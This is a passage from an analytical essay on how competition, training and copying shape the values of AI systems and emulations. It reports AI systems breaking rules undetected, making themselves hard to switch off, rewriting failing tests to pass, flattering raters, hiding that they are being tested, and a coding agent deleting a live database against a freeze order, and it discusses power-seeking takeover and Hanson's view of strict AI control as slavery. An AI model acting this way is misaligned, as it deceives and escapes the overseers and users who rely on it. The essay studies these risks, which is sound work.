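Moral learning is the cause that depends least on wages. On Huemer's account, it requires that minds can recognise moral errors, that some are better at this than others, and that the better ones can persuade the rest of society. Digital minds might meet the first two conditions better than humans do, but the third could be harder to meet. Locke could publish his views on toleration and later readers could go further, but an owner who disliked a digital mind's moral criticism could restore an earlier version that had not yet thought of it.

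## How competition selects values

An owner who restores an earlier version of a digital mind chooses which values to keep running without answering the newer version's criticism. If thousands of owners make the same choice, the values of a whole population can change without anyone persuading any mind. Hanson thinks selection between cultures once kept human norms healthy but has almost stopped, and he hopes digital minds will restart it.

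### Hanson's four quantities

In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson treats cultural evolution as literal natural selection, acting on behaviour that people copy from one another. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* explains, selection only requires that things in one generation give rise to similar things in the next, whether the resemblance comes from genes or teaching.

In the interview *Robin Hanson on Cultural Evolution and Cultural Drift*, Hanson pictures each culture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, one for every way cultures can differ. Cultures in one region of this space thrive and split into new ones, while those outside it shrink and die. The region moves as technology and the environment change. Cultures as a group can follow it only if a few of them already lie where it is heading and then multiply.

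Whether the cloud of cultures keeps up with the moving region depends on four quantities. Variety is the number of separate cultures, and a hundred thousand are more likely than one to include some inside the region. The strength of selection is how much better cultures do inside the region than outside it. The other two quantities make it harder to keep up. The speed of outside change is how fast the region moves, and internal drift is how much cultures change for reasons unrelated to success.

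Hanson worries only about norms that people can't easily vary on their own. Technology and business practice still improve quickly, because a firm can try new software and its rivals will copy it if it works. But nobody can try out a different marriage law alone. Hanson's example is policy on organs for transplant, which he says is different only in Iran. Such norms improve mainly when whole cultures outgrow or replace others. He finds the same pattern in industry, where most innovation comes from good companies replacing bad ones. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 235*, he thinks company cultures usually decay, even though managers can fire almost anyone and could make a fortune by preventing it.

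Hanson writes that in 1700 most people lived in one of several hundred thousand peasant cultures, each with about a thousand members. A village that adopted a harmful custom could lose to its neighbours in the next famine or war. The world's population had been doubling about once every thousand years, so cultures had time to adjust, and each generation tried to live as its parents had.

He thinks all four quantities have since got worse. Governments turned peasants into citizens with a common language and a national market, which left a few hundred national cultures. The elites of those nations now largely share one culture. Wealth, medicine and peace keep unsuccessful cultures alive. The world economy doubles in less than twenty years, and people admire activists who change norms. In *Abstraction Worsens Drift*, he adds that abstract values are hard to copy accurately. A girl who sees her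 mother give bread to a beggar might conclude that she should be generous, or only that her religion requires it. As with fashion, such errors don't cancel out, because many people learn from the same films and historical events.

Hanson suspects that some of this change has a direction, with rich societies returning to the habits of foragers because the pressures that turned foragers into farmers have eased. These habits include more leisure, travel and promiscuity, and less work, religion and fertility. This is in tension with what he told Jim Rutt, that a change is drift only if neither selection nor an evolved programme explains it. If humans evolved to relax when life is easy, then an evolved programme explains the return to forager habits, and it isn't drift by that definition.

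His main evidence is falling fertility. About half a dozen cultural trends contribute to it, and he asks why so many would push in the same harmful direction if culture were working properly. He expects the population to peak and then shrink, and innovation to nearly stop. He expects small religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim, which have been doubling every twenty years, to then take over. At that rate, a group grows about a thousandfold in two centuries.

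Fertility is weak evidence about the rest of morality, however, and Hanson offers no measurements of variety or selection. Countries' values have also grown further apart in the World Values Survey, which counts against his claim about variety. He could reply that these countries are still far fewer than several hundred thousand villages, and that the surveys covered ordinary people while his claim is mostly about elites.

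Hanson's forecast is also less well supported than his diagnosis. He relies on a model by the economist Charles Jones to link population to innovation. *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, a sympathetic essay by the blogger who interviewed Hanson, points out that Jones said his results "are not a forecast". Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, think research institutions have made innovation depend less on population size. Hanson answers that Boyd probably doesn't know the relevant economics.

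### Competition as the cure

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson applies the four quantities to digital minds. He expects outside change to become much faster, with an economy that might double every few months. The speeds of selection and drift then matter only in comparison with that pace.

He sees the great improvement in selection. Like Shulman and Bostrom, he expects rapid copying to push wages down to subsistence unless governments prevent it. Minds with unhelpful norms would then die through poverty, disease or war, as poor peasants once did. The argument only requires that a mind lose its hardware when it can no longer pay for it, so it does not depend on disease, which one reader objected should be easy to prevent in a virtual world.

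Cultural variety could increase or decrease. Cheap communication and specialisation would push digital minds towards a single culture, but groups might differ in how they handle the change from humans to digital minds. Hanson sees no reason for internal drift to be much stronger or weaker than it is now, provided that digital minds inherit both our reluctance to change and our admiration for people who bring it about.

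So only one of the four quantities clearly improves, and the improvement must be large enough to make up for faster outside change. It must also affect the right level. A million copies of one AI model might resemble the branches of one company more than a million villages. Competition between the copies would then reward whichever did the job best, but it could not test the norms they all share, which are the ones that need testing according to Hanson's own theory.

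*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* expresses the hope that people who dislike letting markets run human life will mind less when markets run the lives of AIs. People might spoil this by loving AIs too much and protecting them from competition, as they protect humans, or by hating AIs too much and legally forcing them to follow human culture. The paper recommends seeing AIs as "neither sacred nor Satanic".

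He worries more about strict control. He thinks it could amount to slavery, which would keep digital minds from forming their own cultures and leave everyone drifting together until the slaves revolted, perhaps with bad results for humans. He considers this one of the neglected downsides of AI safety work.

In *AI is Acceleration*, Hanson observes that competition made businesses tightly organised, while people spent much of their new wealth on keeping love, friendship, parenting and government free of competition. He thinks these parts of life have drifted as a result, and that large capitalist organisations will probably constrain them in the end. Competition among AIs on subsistence wages could make this happen sooner. Many people would regard the freedom to love and raise children as they like as part of what makes a future good, so using competition to correct value drift would remove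 something they wanted to save.

### Adaptive for whom?

A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* complained that Hanson uses "adaptive" in several senses without distinguishing them. A culture can be adaptive because it spreads by conquest, imitation or births. It can be adaptive for its members' genes because they have many surviving children. An AI can be adaptive in a market because it earns money, so its owner runs more copies. Someone might also call an AI adaptive for human culture if it helps that culture or its members to last.

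These can easily conflict. Suppose an AI sells luxury holidays so well that its owner runs a million copies of it, and many of its customers put off having children to pay for the trips. The AI is adaptive in the market but bad for its customers' genetic success. The reader argues that capitalism works like this in general, since companies compete with families for people's time and money. If so, Hanson is recommending more of what caused low fertility, the main symptom he points to.

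Modern culture also looks very different depending on which sense we use. Its members have few children, but it has spread over most of the world, largely because other people wanted to join or copy it. Falling fertility might itself be a result of selection. When children learned nearly everything from their parents, an idea that discouraged parenthood spread less. Once schools, employers and the media pass ideas on to strangers, the same idea can spread widely, since people without children may have more time to promote it. Competition between ideas would then be strong, and making it stronger would not raise the birth rate. Hanson could still say that a culture can't sustain itself through recruits forever, but that depends on whether the groups with many children can keep those children in the group.

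Another critique, *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument*, argues that only people attached to a culture have a reason to mind its replacement. On this view, if the Amish replace liberal Western culture, a fitter culture has replaced a less fit one and selection has worked as it should. Hanson agreed that attachment is the reason to mind, and said that Romans who liked their culture should likewise have wanted to prevent its fall. He added that the collapse of a culture this global would probably do widespread damage.

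That reply is reasonable, but it means Hanson values survival as a way to keep other things he cares about, and selection keeps those only if they help a culture compete. In *Considerations on Cultural Drift*, he expects a poorer and less innovative future to discard even truth-seeking, which he holds sacred. His interviewer doubts this, because truth is useful. Digital minds in a fast-growing economy might have more use for it than farmers would, but we would still have to ask whether each of the other values we hope they will keep helps them compete.

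### The Price equation

The geneticist George Price found a formula that separates selection from every change that happens within lineages. Give each mind in a population a number *z* for some trait, such as 1 if it cares about others' welfare and 0 if it doesn't. Let *w* be the number of minds that descend from it in the next period, counting the mind itself if it survives. Let Δ*z* be the difference between its descendants' average trait and its own. With bars for averages over the whole population, the equation is

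*w̄* Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w* Δ*z*).

The left side is the change in the population's average trait, multiplied by average growth. The covariance on the right is the selection term, which measures whether minds with more of the trait leave more descendants. The last term is the average change between minds and their descendants, weighted by the number of descendants. It includes moral learning, responses to new circumstances and errors in copying. Luck can affect either term, because a view may also spread when its holders happen to get more imitators, as in the village model.

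Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all AIs care about others' welfare and spend their surplus on it, so their numbers stay the same. The other half reinvest everything and grow by 10 percent a period. The average growth factor, *w*, is then 1.05. If *z* is 1 for caring AIs and 0 for the rest, the average of *w* times *z* is 0.5, so the covariance is 0.5 − 1.05 × 0.5 = −0.025. If no lineage changes its values, the caring share falls by 0.025/1.05, from 50 percent to 47.6 percent.

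No caring AI dies or changes its mind, and their number stays the same, but their share of the population falls to 28 percent after ten periods and below 1 percent after fifty. Even if only one AI in a hundred is uncaring at the start, the uncaring make up half the population after about 48 periods. Selection would have no effect only if there were no uncaring AIs at all.

Persuasion could offset this. After one period there are 110 uncaring AIs for every 100 caring ones, so persuading 5 of the 110, or about 4.5 percent, would restore equality. In the equation, these converts add 0.025 to the last term, which cancels the covariance. If persuaders win over a constant fraction of the uncaring AIs each period, the caring share settles at eleven times that fraction, so persuading 1 percent keeps the share at 11 percent. If they persuade more than about 9 percent each period, all the AIs eventually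 come to care.

By human standards, 4.5 percent a period may be a lot. In the American surveys that Kiley and Vaisey analysed, no more than 5 percent of adults lastingly changed their views on any question over about four years, and not all in the same direction. Digital minds might be more open to argument, but they would also have less time. If uncaring AIs double their numbers every three months, they grow by 10 percent in under two weeks. The uncaring AIs will also have more and more money to spend on persuading others.

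Selection is therefore harder for moral learning to overcome than random drift. Even slow progress can eventually exceed drift, but selection can worsen values as steadily as learning improves them. If learning moves a society 0.05 towards better values in each period while selection moves it 0.06 away, the society loses 0.01 per period, and the loss grows over time.

### Why selection might favour selfish AIs

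In the example, caring slows growth by assumption. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives reasons to expect this of real AIs. He calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI's own information, often at others' expense, whether or not the AI intends it. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this sense.

Hendrycks relies on three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin. There must be variation, later versions must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He expects AIs to meet all three because armies and companies will want different AIs for different jobs, developers will build new systems from old code and data, and customers will buy more of whatever works. Each condition also matters in Price's equation. The covariance is zero if there is no variation or if all variants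 spread equally fast, and if descendants did not resemble their ancestors at all, the last term would cancel the effect of selection.

In his main example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and another tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and safe. Over many occasions it should earn more, and other companies will copy it. Systems that make themselves hard to remove will also last longer, because an owner can easily switch off a system that stands alone but will hesitate to switch off one that runs the payroll.

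Selection also produces altruism, as when vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours, but Hendrycks doubts that this would help humans. AIs might return favours only as long as we had something to offer. In biology, a gene for helping relatives spreads if the benefit to them, multiplied by how closely related they are, exceeds what the helper loses. An exact copy is as closely related as possible, so selection could make AIs generous to their own copies without giving them the same reason to help us. All-AI teams would outcompete teams of AIs and humans once the humans added nothing.

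He also doesn't want to rely on AIs reasoning their way to morality. That would work only if reason can discover moral truths, acting on those truths is good for humans, and AIs will act on them. If each of these had an independent 80 percent chance of being true (an invented figure), there would be only about a 50 percent chance that all three were true. Even a sincere utilitarian AI might decide to replace humans with minds that turn resources into pleasure more efficiently.

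That last danger threatens humans, but unlike the others, it would not mean that selection had corrupted the successors' values. A utilitarian might consider the result a moral success. Hendrycks also accepts that AIs could find it worthwhile to cooperate with each other. So selection might produce a society whose members treat each other decently but neglect us, much as people can be kind to their neighbours and still eat factory-farmed chicken.

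A weakness of the argument is that humans, at least at first, decide which AIs to copy. Dog breeders have made some breeds very gentle because buyers wanted gentle dogs and could see how they behaved. Hendrycks agrees that being useful helps an AI spread, but so does seeming useful, and he thinks competition will lead companies to check less and less. A buyer may also be happy with an AI that harms somebody else. Selection by customers should therefore favour good conduct only where the customer both notices it and benefits from it, which leaves out much of morality.

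His historical evidence supports only part of this. IBM's chess program Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect, whereas later, stronger systems learned for themselves in ways their makers struggle to explain. This shows that developers will give up a useful safety property for better performance, but not that the systems became more selfish.

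Hanson and Hendrycks largely agree about what free competition among AIs would do but disagree about whether to allow it. Hanson fears that selection could be too weak to keep cultures alive. Hendrycks wants to weaken selection, partly for the AIs' own sake, because arms races waste resources and the winners might not be happy.

### Whether good values have to cost anything

There is also an argument that competition would stop affecting values if every patient agent used the same winning strategy, whatever it ultimately wanted. An AI that cares about others and plans far ahead would notice that giving its surplus away now leaves it with less influence later. It could reinvest everything, as the uncaring AIs do, and help others once the competition ends. Both kinds would then grow by 10 percent a period, the covariance would be zero, and the caring share would stay at 50 percent. After fifty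 periods, the caring AIs would have about 117 times as much to give as at the start.

This works only if the AI that finally spends the money still has the values of the one that saved it. A careful AI would therefore check its future selves and successors, while one that is content with any powerful successor can skip the checks and adopt new designs sooner. Suppose the checks reduce growth from 10 to 8 percent a period. The careful AIs, initially half the population, would then shrink to 29 percent of it after fifty periods and 1 percent after 250, which is still a decline but a much slower one than before. The competition must also end eventually, or AIs must at least be able to keep what they have. Otherwise, any AI that stops to help others starts to fall behind.

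Some values require immediate action. An AI that wants less suffering in the distant future can postpone its spending, but one that refuses to lie or to exploit its workers has to refuse today. Patience therefore protects goals for the distant future much better than rules about how to behave in the meantime, and much of ordinary morality consists of such rules.

Competition sometimes favors good conduct. Imagine traders who meet at random. Two honest traders earn 3 each because they keep doing business. A cheat who meets an honest trader earns 2 from a single deal and leaves the other with nothing, and two cheats earn 1 each. If a share *p* of traders are honest, an honest trader earns 3*p* on average and a cheat earns 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Honest traders therefore earn more than cheats when *p* is above one half and less when it is below. So the same competition would spread honesty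 in a population that began 60 percent honest and eliminate it in one that began 40 percent honest. In a case like this, the effect of competition on the successors' values depends on the values they start with.

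## What AI systems inherit from human values

Brain emulations would start with the values of the particular people whose brains were copied. An employer who could choose among a thousand scanned volunteers would probably make most copies from the few who worked hardest and least minded being copied. If ten people supplied nearly all the emulations, an odd opinion held by one of them could start out shared by a tenth of the emulated population. The average emulation might therefore be quite unlike the average human, even though each emulation would resemble the person it was copied from. Emulations would also face new circumstances from the first day, since they need no food and can't have children in the usual way.

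Developers train an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until its output scores better on some measure. Its values, if it has any, are a by-product of which outputs score well, and are not copied in directly. Most of today's leading systems are large language models, and developers use different measures at different stages of their training.

### Where values could enter

In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly by human writers, and learns to predict the next word. Its penalty for each word is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that writers who begin "Smacking children is" continue with "wrong" 70 percent of the time and "fine" 30 percent. The model's average penalty is lowest, at 0.61, if it gives "wrong" a probability of 0.7 and "fine" 0.3. If it strongly favored one answer,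 giving "wrong" 0.99 and "fine" 0.01, its average penalty would rise to 1.39.

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, not for agreeing with them, so it has to learn to continue a war criminal's memoirs as convincingly as a nun's letters. The model also learns from people who write rather than from humanity as a whole, so a man who posts a thousand angry comments influences it more than all the people who post nothing.

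Developers then train the model on feedback. They show people two answers to the same request, ask which is better, and fit a score *r* to every answer so that the probability of a rater preferring A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)). An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73 percent of the time. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. Often another AI does the rating. Either way, this training rewards whatever looks good to the rater at the time, so the model learns to flatter if raters can't tell that a flattering answer is false.

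Some developers also write down principles. In Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, such as avoiding harm. An AI judge then picks which of two answers fits the principle better, so training rewards agreement with the judge's interpretation. Outsiders can read the principles and object to them, which is harder to do with the tastes of a few hundred raters. But a phrase like "respect human dignity" leaves many cases unsettled, so the judge has to interpret it using what it learned from human writing.

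The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks. The model tries to repair a program or solve a mathematical problem, a checker grades the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Because this stage rewards passing the check, a model that rewrites a failing test to make it pass gets the same reward as one that repairs the program, unless somebody has thought to look for this. Human values affect this stage only through people's choice of tasks and checks. It is also the stage most like the competition Hendrycks describes, in which an AI that breaks rules without getting caught does better than one that keeps them.

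How much a model keeps of what it learned from human text depends on how heavy its later training is. Developers often penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If the model originally gave a response with probability *p*, and the response earns reward *r*, then the ideal result of training gives the response a probability proportional to *p* × e^(*r*/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model trained on human text cheats on 1 percent of tasks, and cheating earns one more point than honest work. Training raises cheating to about 7 percent with β = 0.5, and to 99.6 percent with β = 0.1. These numbers are illustrative, but they show why both sides of the argument about human data can be right. A habit from pretraining may survive light training and disappear under heavy training of the same kind.

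### Children or corporations

Barnett's point that AIs pretrained on human data will largely share our moral concepts is a good reply to the idea that an AI's goals are a random draw from all possible goals. A language model can explain why a broken promise hurts, which it would not have learned from anything like a random draw.

Hanson adds a commercial reason. Lantz paraphrases him in *Tales from the Drift Wars* as saying that AIs which act as if they have our values will sell best, so companies will make them act that way. Hanson thinks children acquire values in much the same way, with adults pressing them to act as if they held certain values until eventually they do. When Grace objected that ChatGPT can only pretend to care about something, and only briefly, Hanson answered that its descendants will really care.

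The comparison with children overlooks that a toddler who has to say sorry already minds when other people are upset, which probably helps turn the performance into a conviction. Confidence tricksters spend years acting as if they care about their victims, and it doesn't make them caring. So pressure to act well may give some learners good values but only teach others to imitate them, and customers would pay for AI systems of either kind.

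Barnett admits that an AI could have human concepts without human preferences. *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* analyses a 2018 post by Christiano whose comparison of AIs with corporations shows how this could happen. A soft drinks company consists of humans, communicates in human language and uses its detailed knowledge of what makes a child's birthday happy to sell soft drinks. Its staff may love their own children, but the company rewards them for sales, and managers who forgo too many sales lose their jobs. Having human concepts, or even being made of humans, therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will pursue what humans care about.

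Christiano also worried that developers could make an AI with a corporation's goals seem more human than humans do, so that people who doubted its good intentions would look like monsters. But he did not think either comparison, with children or with corporations, was accurate enough to settle the question. Developers try to train language models to be kind in millions of separate conversations, which nobody does with a corporation. On the other hand, a corporation depends on employees who can refuse to do something terrible, and an AI may have no equivalent of a reluctant employee.

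Part of the disagreement is about what counts as similar. Hanson asked Grace to consider a person who likes a certain song. That person might not mind losing the song if people still liked hip hop, losing hip hop if people still liked music, or even losing music if some other difficult and expressive skill replaced it. Hanson said it bothered him that there was no principle for deciding where to stop. Successors who composed patterns of radio waves for each other to admire would resemble us only at the most abstract level. The same problem arises with the desire for profit. When Grace worried about AIs that just want profit, Hanson pointed out that people want it too. She replied that people want it for the sake of other things, such as being liked, and he doubted that we know our own motives well enough to tell.

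How closely we should expect AIs' values to match ours also depends on how they come to power. Suppose that 95 of every 100 advanced systems have values close to ours and five do not. If 1 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second would seize power against our wishes, about two thirds of the systems that seized power would have values unlike ours. The pretraining argument describes typical systems, and those behind a violent takeover would be atypical. This problem does not arise if AIs outnumber us or if we hand over power willingly, since typical systems could then become our successors.

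### What models choose when asked

Researchers have begun to measure the values of language models directly. They usually ask a model to choose between two outcomes, thousands of times, and say that it "prefers" the one it picks more often, without implying anything about feelings.

The best known of these studies is *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property", and put pairs of them to 23 models. The models had to answer "A" or "B". Every pair appeared in both orders, so a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent. The researchers then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen so that the probability of picking *x* over *y* came as close as possible to

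Φ((μ_x − μ_y)/√(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a model's choices were a jumble, no set of utilities would predict them well.

The utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A. Random choices would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. The utilities also predicted some answers to open questions. When Mazeika and colleagues asked questions such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 percent of the time.

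Some of the models' preferences resembled human ones. More capable models tended to be more strongly opposed to gaining power by force. When choosing between money now and more money later, the larger models increasingly discounted the future along a hyperbolic curve, as people tend to do.

Others were preferences that few people would defend. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve of the form *a* ln *N* + *b* to the utility of *N* lives there, then found the numbers of lives at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. When asked directly, the same model may deny that it puts one country's people above another's. So a model can produce such a ranking even though most of the human writing it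 learned from was presumably by people who would find the ranking repellent.

More capable models also had more similar utilities, even across model families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that overlapping pretraining data is the reason. If so, many of our successors might start from nearly the same values, whoever built them, and there would be less of the variety that Hanson thinks healthy selection needs. Greater similarity between models doesn't necessarily bring their values closer to ours, though.

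In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) doubt that these preferences are as coherent as they look. They reason that someone who really prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took statements from the earlier study and wrote six variations of each, three that made the outcome less worth choosing and three that made it more so. In an invented example, a polluted river becomes clean enough to sit beside, then to fish in, and finally to drink from. After discarding unclear cases, they had 100 of these seven-step ladders, and they compared every step with 30 unrelated statements, 20 times each. A model passed on a given ladder and unrelated statement if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one.

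GPT-5.4, from OpenAI, passed 41 percent of the time when it answered at once and 59 percent when it could reason first. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54 and 74 percent, so coherence did not simply grow with size. The test is strict because one small dip anywhere on the ladder counts as a failure, although a model that rejected all seven versions every time would pass. Ajayi and colleagues also used AI models to write the ladders and to help check that each step was an improvement, so part of what they measured may be disagreement between models. Still, the results make it hard to treat a model's choices as a full system of values. The gain from reasoning also suggests that a model's first answer may differ from the one it would give after some thought.

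Other researchers have asked whose opinions the models resemble. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put questions from American opinion polls to nine models and compared the answers with those of 60 groups of Americans. Models that had only been pretrained gave answers closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. After training on human feedback, OpenAI's models gave answers closer to those of people who were liberal, well educated and well paid. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave questions from the World Values Survey to an OpenAI model and found that the more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less the model's answers resembled those of people there.

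All these models are now old, but Mazeika and colleagues later found something similar. They elicited models' preferences over 150 American policies and compared them with simulated preferences of politicians. Most models formed a tight cluster, which they connect with earlier reports of a left-leaning bias. If this pattern lasts, trained successors would start with values near those of some humans and much further from those of others. A retired teacher in Boston, for example, might find their first opinions more agreeable than a farmer in rural Pakistan would.

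### What models do

People often fail to act on the values they profess, and models may too. Anthropic tested this by studying how its own models behaved in real conversations. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) began with 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the answer called for judgment and not just facts. To protect users' privacy, the study had another copy of the model read the conversations and list the values that each answer showed. For example, if a user complained about her job and Claude suggested that she reshape her role, the answer might be listed as valuing personal agency.

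The list contained 3,307 values, but a few appeared far more often than the rest. Helpfulness and professionalism each appeared in 23 percent of the conversations, transparency and clarity each in 17 percent, and thoroughness in 14 percent. Claude strongly resisted what a user wanted in only 3 percent of conversations, typically when the request was likely to break Anthropic's rules. It often expressed the same values as the user, such as authenticity, but it responded to deception with honesty.

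These are the values of a good employee, which is what Anthropic was trying to produce. They show that training can instil a way of working that holds up across a huge range of ordinary requests. They are weaker evidence of why a system works that way, because Huang and colleagues define a value as any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence an answer. A system that cared about users would get the same labels as one that had learned to sound caring. The labels also came from a Claude model judging Claude, although human reviewers agreed with them in 98.8 percent of the cases they checked.

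Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested for motives more directly. They first used the forced-choice method to measure the preferences of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities predicted held-out choices with 94 percent accuracy. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. Each task was part of a competition in which a sponsor would pay for some outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome high for half of the entries and low for the other half. Three AI judges compared the two versions without knowing which was which.

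The models did not try harder for the outcomes they ranked high, as they should have if the preferences worked as motives. Entries written for those outcomes won 51.2 percent of the decided comparisons, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better work, because entries written after a plain appeal to make an effort beat entries written without one 77 percent of the time.

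The forced choices may reveal opinions rather than goals. That would make GPT-4o's ranking of nationalities less alarming, but it would make the nicer preferences equally less reassuring. Alternatively, the models may have behaved like good professionals. A conscientious translator doesn't do worse work when the client will spend the profits on a cause she finds dull.

But the models did react to one kind of outcome, in which winning would fund something plainly harmful that developers probably train models to avoid. Their entries then won only 40.5 percent of the time against entries with no sponsor, even after Zhou and Ackerman had removed outright refusals. So aversions that developers trained deliberately may influence a model's work even when preferences it picked up incidentally do not. That fits Hanson's view of AIs as products better than it fits the idea that their values come mainly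 from human text.

Deliberate training can also go wrong in unexpected ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered a programming request with insecure code and did not mention the flaw. The examples did not discuss ethics or politics. Yet when the researchers asked the new model a set of open questions unrelated to programming, about a fifth of its answers were malicious, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The malicious answers included dangerous suggestions for bored users and claims that AIs should enslave humans.

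The researchers then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The assistant gave the same code as before, but the training no longer made the model malicious. Evidently, the model had become malicious because of what the code implied about the assistant that wrote it, not because of the code itself.

This result partly supports both sides. The model seems to have learned from human writing that a person who secretly sabotages a customer's program is probably malicious in other ways too, and to have generalised accordingly. Barnett expects models to share this kind of concept with humans. The result also suggests that rewarding honest work in a few areas could make a model more honest in general. But human writing also teaches a model what a malicious assistant is like, and 6,000 examples, a tiny amount compared with its pretraining, were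 enough to move this model some way from decent behaviour towards malicious behaviour. Models seem to learn many kinds of character from human text, and the later stages of training strongly influence which of them users encounter.

### From ordinary cases to great power

Nearly all of this evidence comes from models answering questions or doing small jobs for people, whereas their successors would run economies and armies. Good conduct in the first setting may be weak evidence of good conduct in the second, because different values can lead to the same conduct until circumstances change.

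One AI assistant might value its users' wellbeing and another their approval. In ordinary work, the best way to win approval is usually to help, so both assistants give the same answers and training can't distinguish them. But if each ran a country's schools, newspapers and police, the first would still have to help people to achieve its goal, while the second could win approval more easily by controlling what people hear or frightening them into saying they are satisfied.

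This problem gets worse as a system becomes more capable, even if its setting stays the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 99 percent of the ways to please a customer also do the customer good, while the other 1 percent please the customer even more but do harm, as an addictive game might. An assistant that seeks only to please and knows just one way, picked at random, will do harm 1 percent of the time. If it can compare 100 ways and take the most pleasing, it will choose a harmful one 63 percent of the time, and with 1,000 ways it will almost always do so. A small gap between what the assistant seeks and what is good for people therefore does more harm as the assistant gets better at searching, even though its values have not changed.

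Unfamiliar questions raise a different problem, because AI systems may have little to inherit. People have written a great deal about promises and theft, but almost nothing from experience about how many votes a mind should have if it can make a thousand copies of itself overnight. A model will still give an answer, but it has to extend concepts that developed among beings who can't be copied. Two models that agree about every familiar case could extend those concepts differently, as could two people.

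More testing of the usual kind can't close this gap. If a system behaved well in all of 300,000 ordinary conversations, we could be 95 percent confident that it would misbehave in fewer than about one in 100,000 conversations of the same kind. That estimate doesn't cover situations missing from the sample. Developers can invent scenarios in which a model seems to have great power, but a capable model may notice that it is being tested. Nobody can give a model control of a real government as a trial and then take that control back if the trial goes badly.

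Signs of difficulty have already appeared in much less powerful systems that act on their own rather than just answer questions. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin reported that an AI coding agent from Replit had deleted his live database. He had ordered a freeze and told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. Replit had strong commercial reasons to make its agent obey such an order, but the incident shows that it had not managed to. The agent's values need not have been alien, since overeager employees also exceed their authority, sometimes for the customer's sake.

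These doubts also apply to emulations. We would know far more about how an emulated nurse thinks than about how a language model does, because she would have the same kind of brain as other humans. But we could not infer from her kindness on a hospital ward how she would behave as a million copies with an army, and humans with absolute power have often abused it.

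## How values pass from one generation of digital minds to the next

An emulated human mind that copied itself would pass on its values exactly. Trained systems have so far passed on their values less directly. Every few months a developer trains a new model, often partly on text that older models wrote, and tests whether it behaves acceptably. Both methods are very different from raising a child, so even if the first digital minds share our values, later ones may keep or lose them in ways that human families never could.

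### Five differences from human inheritance

Children work out their parents' values from what the parents say and do, and often get them slightly wrong. A computer can copy a file without error and keep it intact. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mind takes up a million billion bits and that each stored bit has a one in a million chance of flipping in any year. A lone copy would pick up about a billion errors a year. If the owner keeps seven copies and once a year resets each bit to whatever most of them hold, an error survives only when at least four copies fail at the same bit in the same year, which should happen about once in 30 million years.

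A copy that keeps running will have experiences and may change its mind. An owner who wants no drift therefore has to keep restoring the original, which also erases whatever the copy has learned. If a sugar planter of 1700 had left such a copy, and his heirs had restored it every morning, it would still defend slavery today. In Price's equation, restoring the original reduces the change between minds and their descendants to zero, leaving only selection between lineages.

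Digital generations could also be much shorter than human ones. If a new model replaced the old one every six months, fifty generations would pass in the 25 years of a human one. If each digital generation changed values as much as a human one does, random changes would move them about seven times as far in that time, because random drift grows with the square root of the number of generations. Steady learning would move them fifty times as far. Shorter generations therefore increase learning more than drift, but only if each one learns as much as a human generation does. Some moral evidence arrives slowly however fast anyone thinks. For example, researchers studying what smacking does to children have to wait for the children to grow up.

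The number of independent lineages matters more for drift than the number of minds. Suppose ten developers each run a hundred million copies of one model. When a developer releases a new model, all hundred million copies change together. If each new model takes its view on a question from a randomly chosen developer's model, the billion minds drift like a population of ten. With opinion evenly split at first and two generations a year, one view would displace the other in about seven years on average. The effective number of lineages may be even lower than ten. If new models copy one source half the time and nine others equally often the rest of the time, two new models will share a source 28 percent of the time, as they would if there were fewer than four equally copied sources.

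Good arguments also have less effect when there are few lineages. Suppose the better of two views attracts 1 percent more imitators in each generation. If the lineages start evenly split, the better view's chance of winning is about 1/(1 + e^(−*Ns*)), where *N* is the number of lineages and *s* is the advantage, here 0.01. That is 52 percent with ten lineages, 73 percent with a hundred, and near certainty with a thousand. But developers don't pick their models' views at random, and a developer that successfully trained every new model on the same written principles might see hardly any drift.

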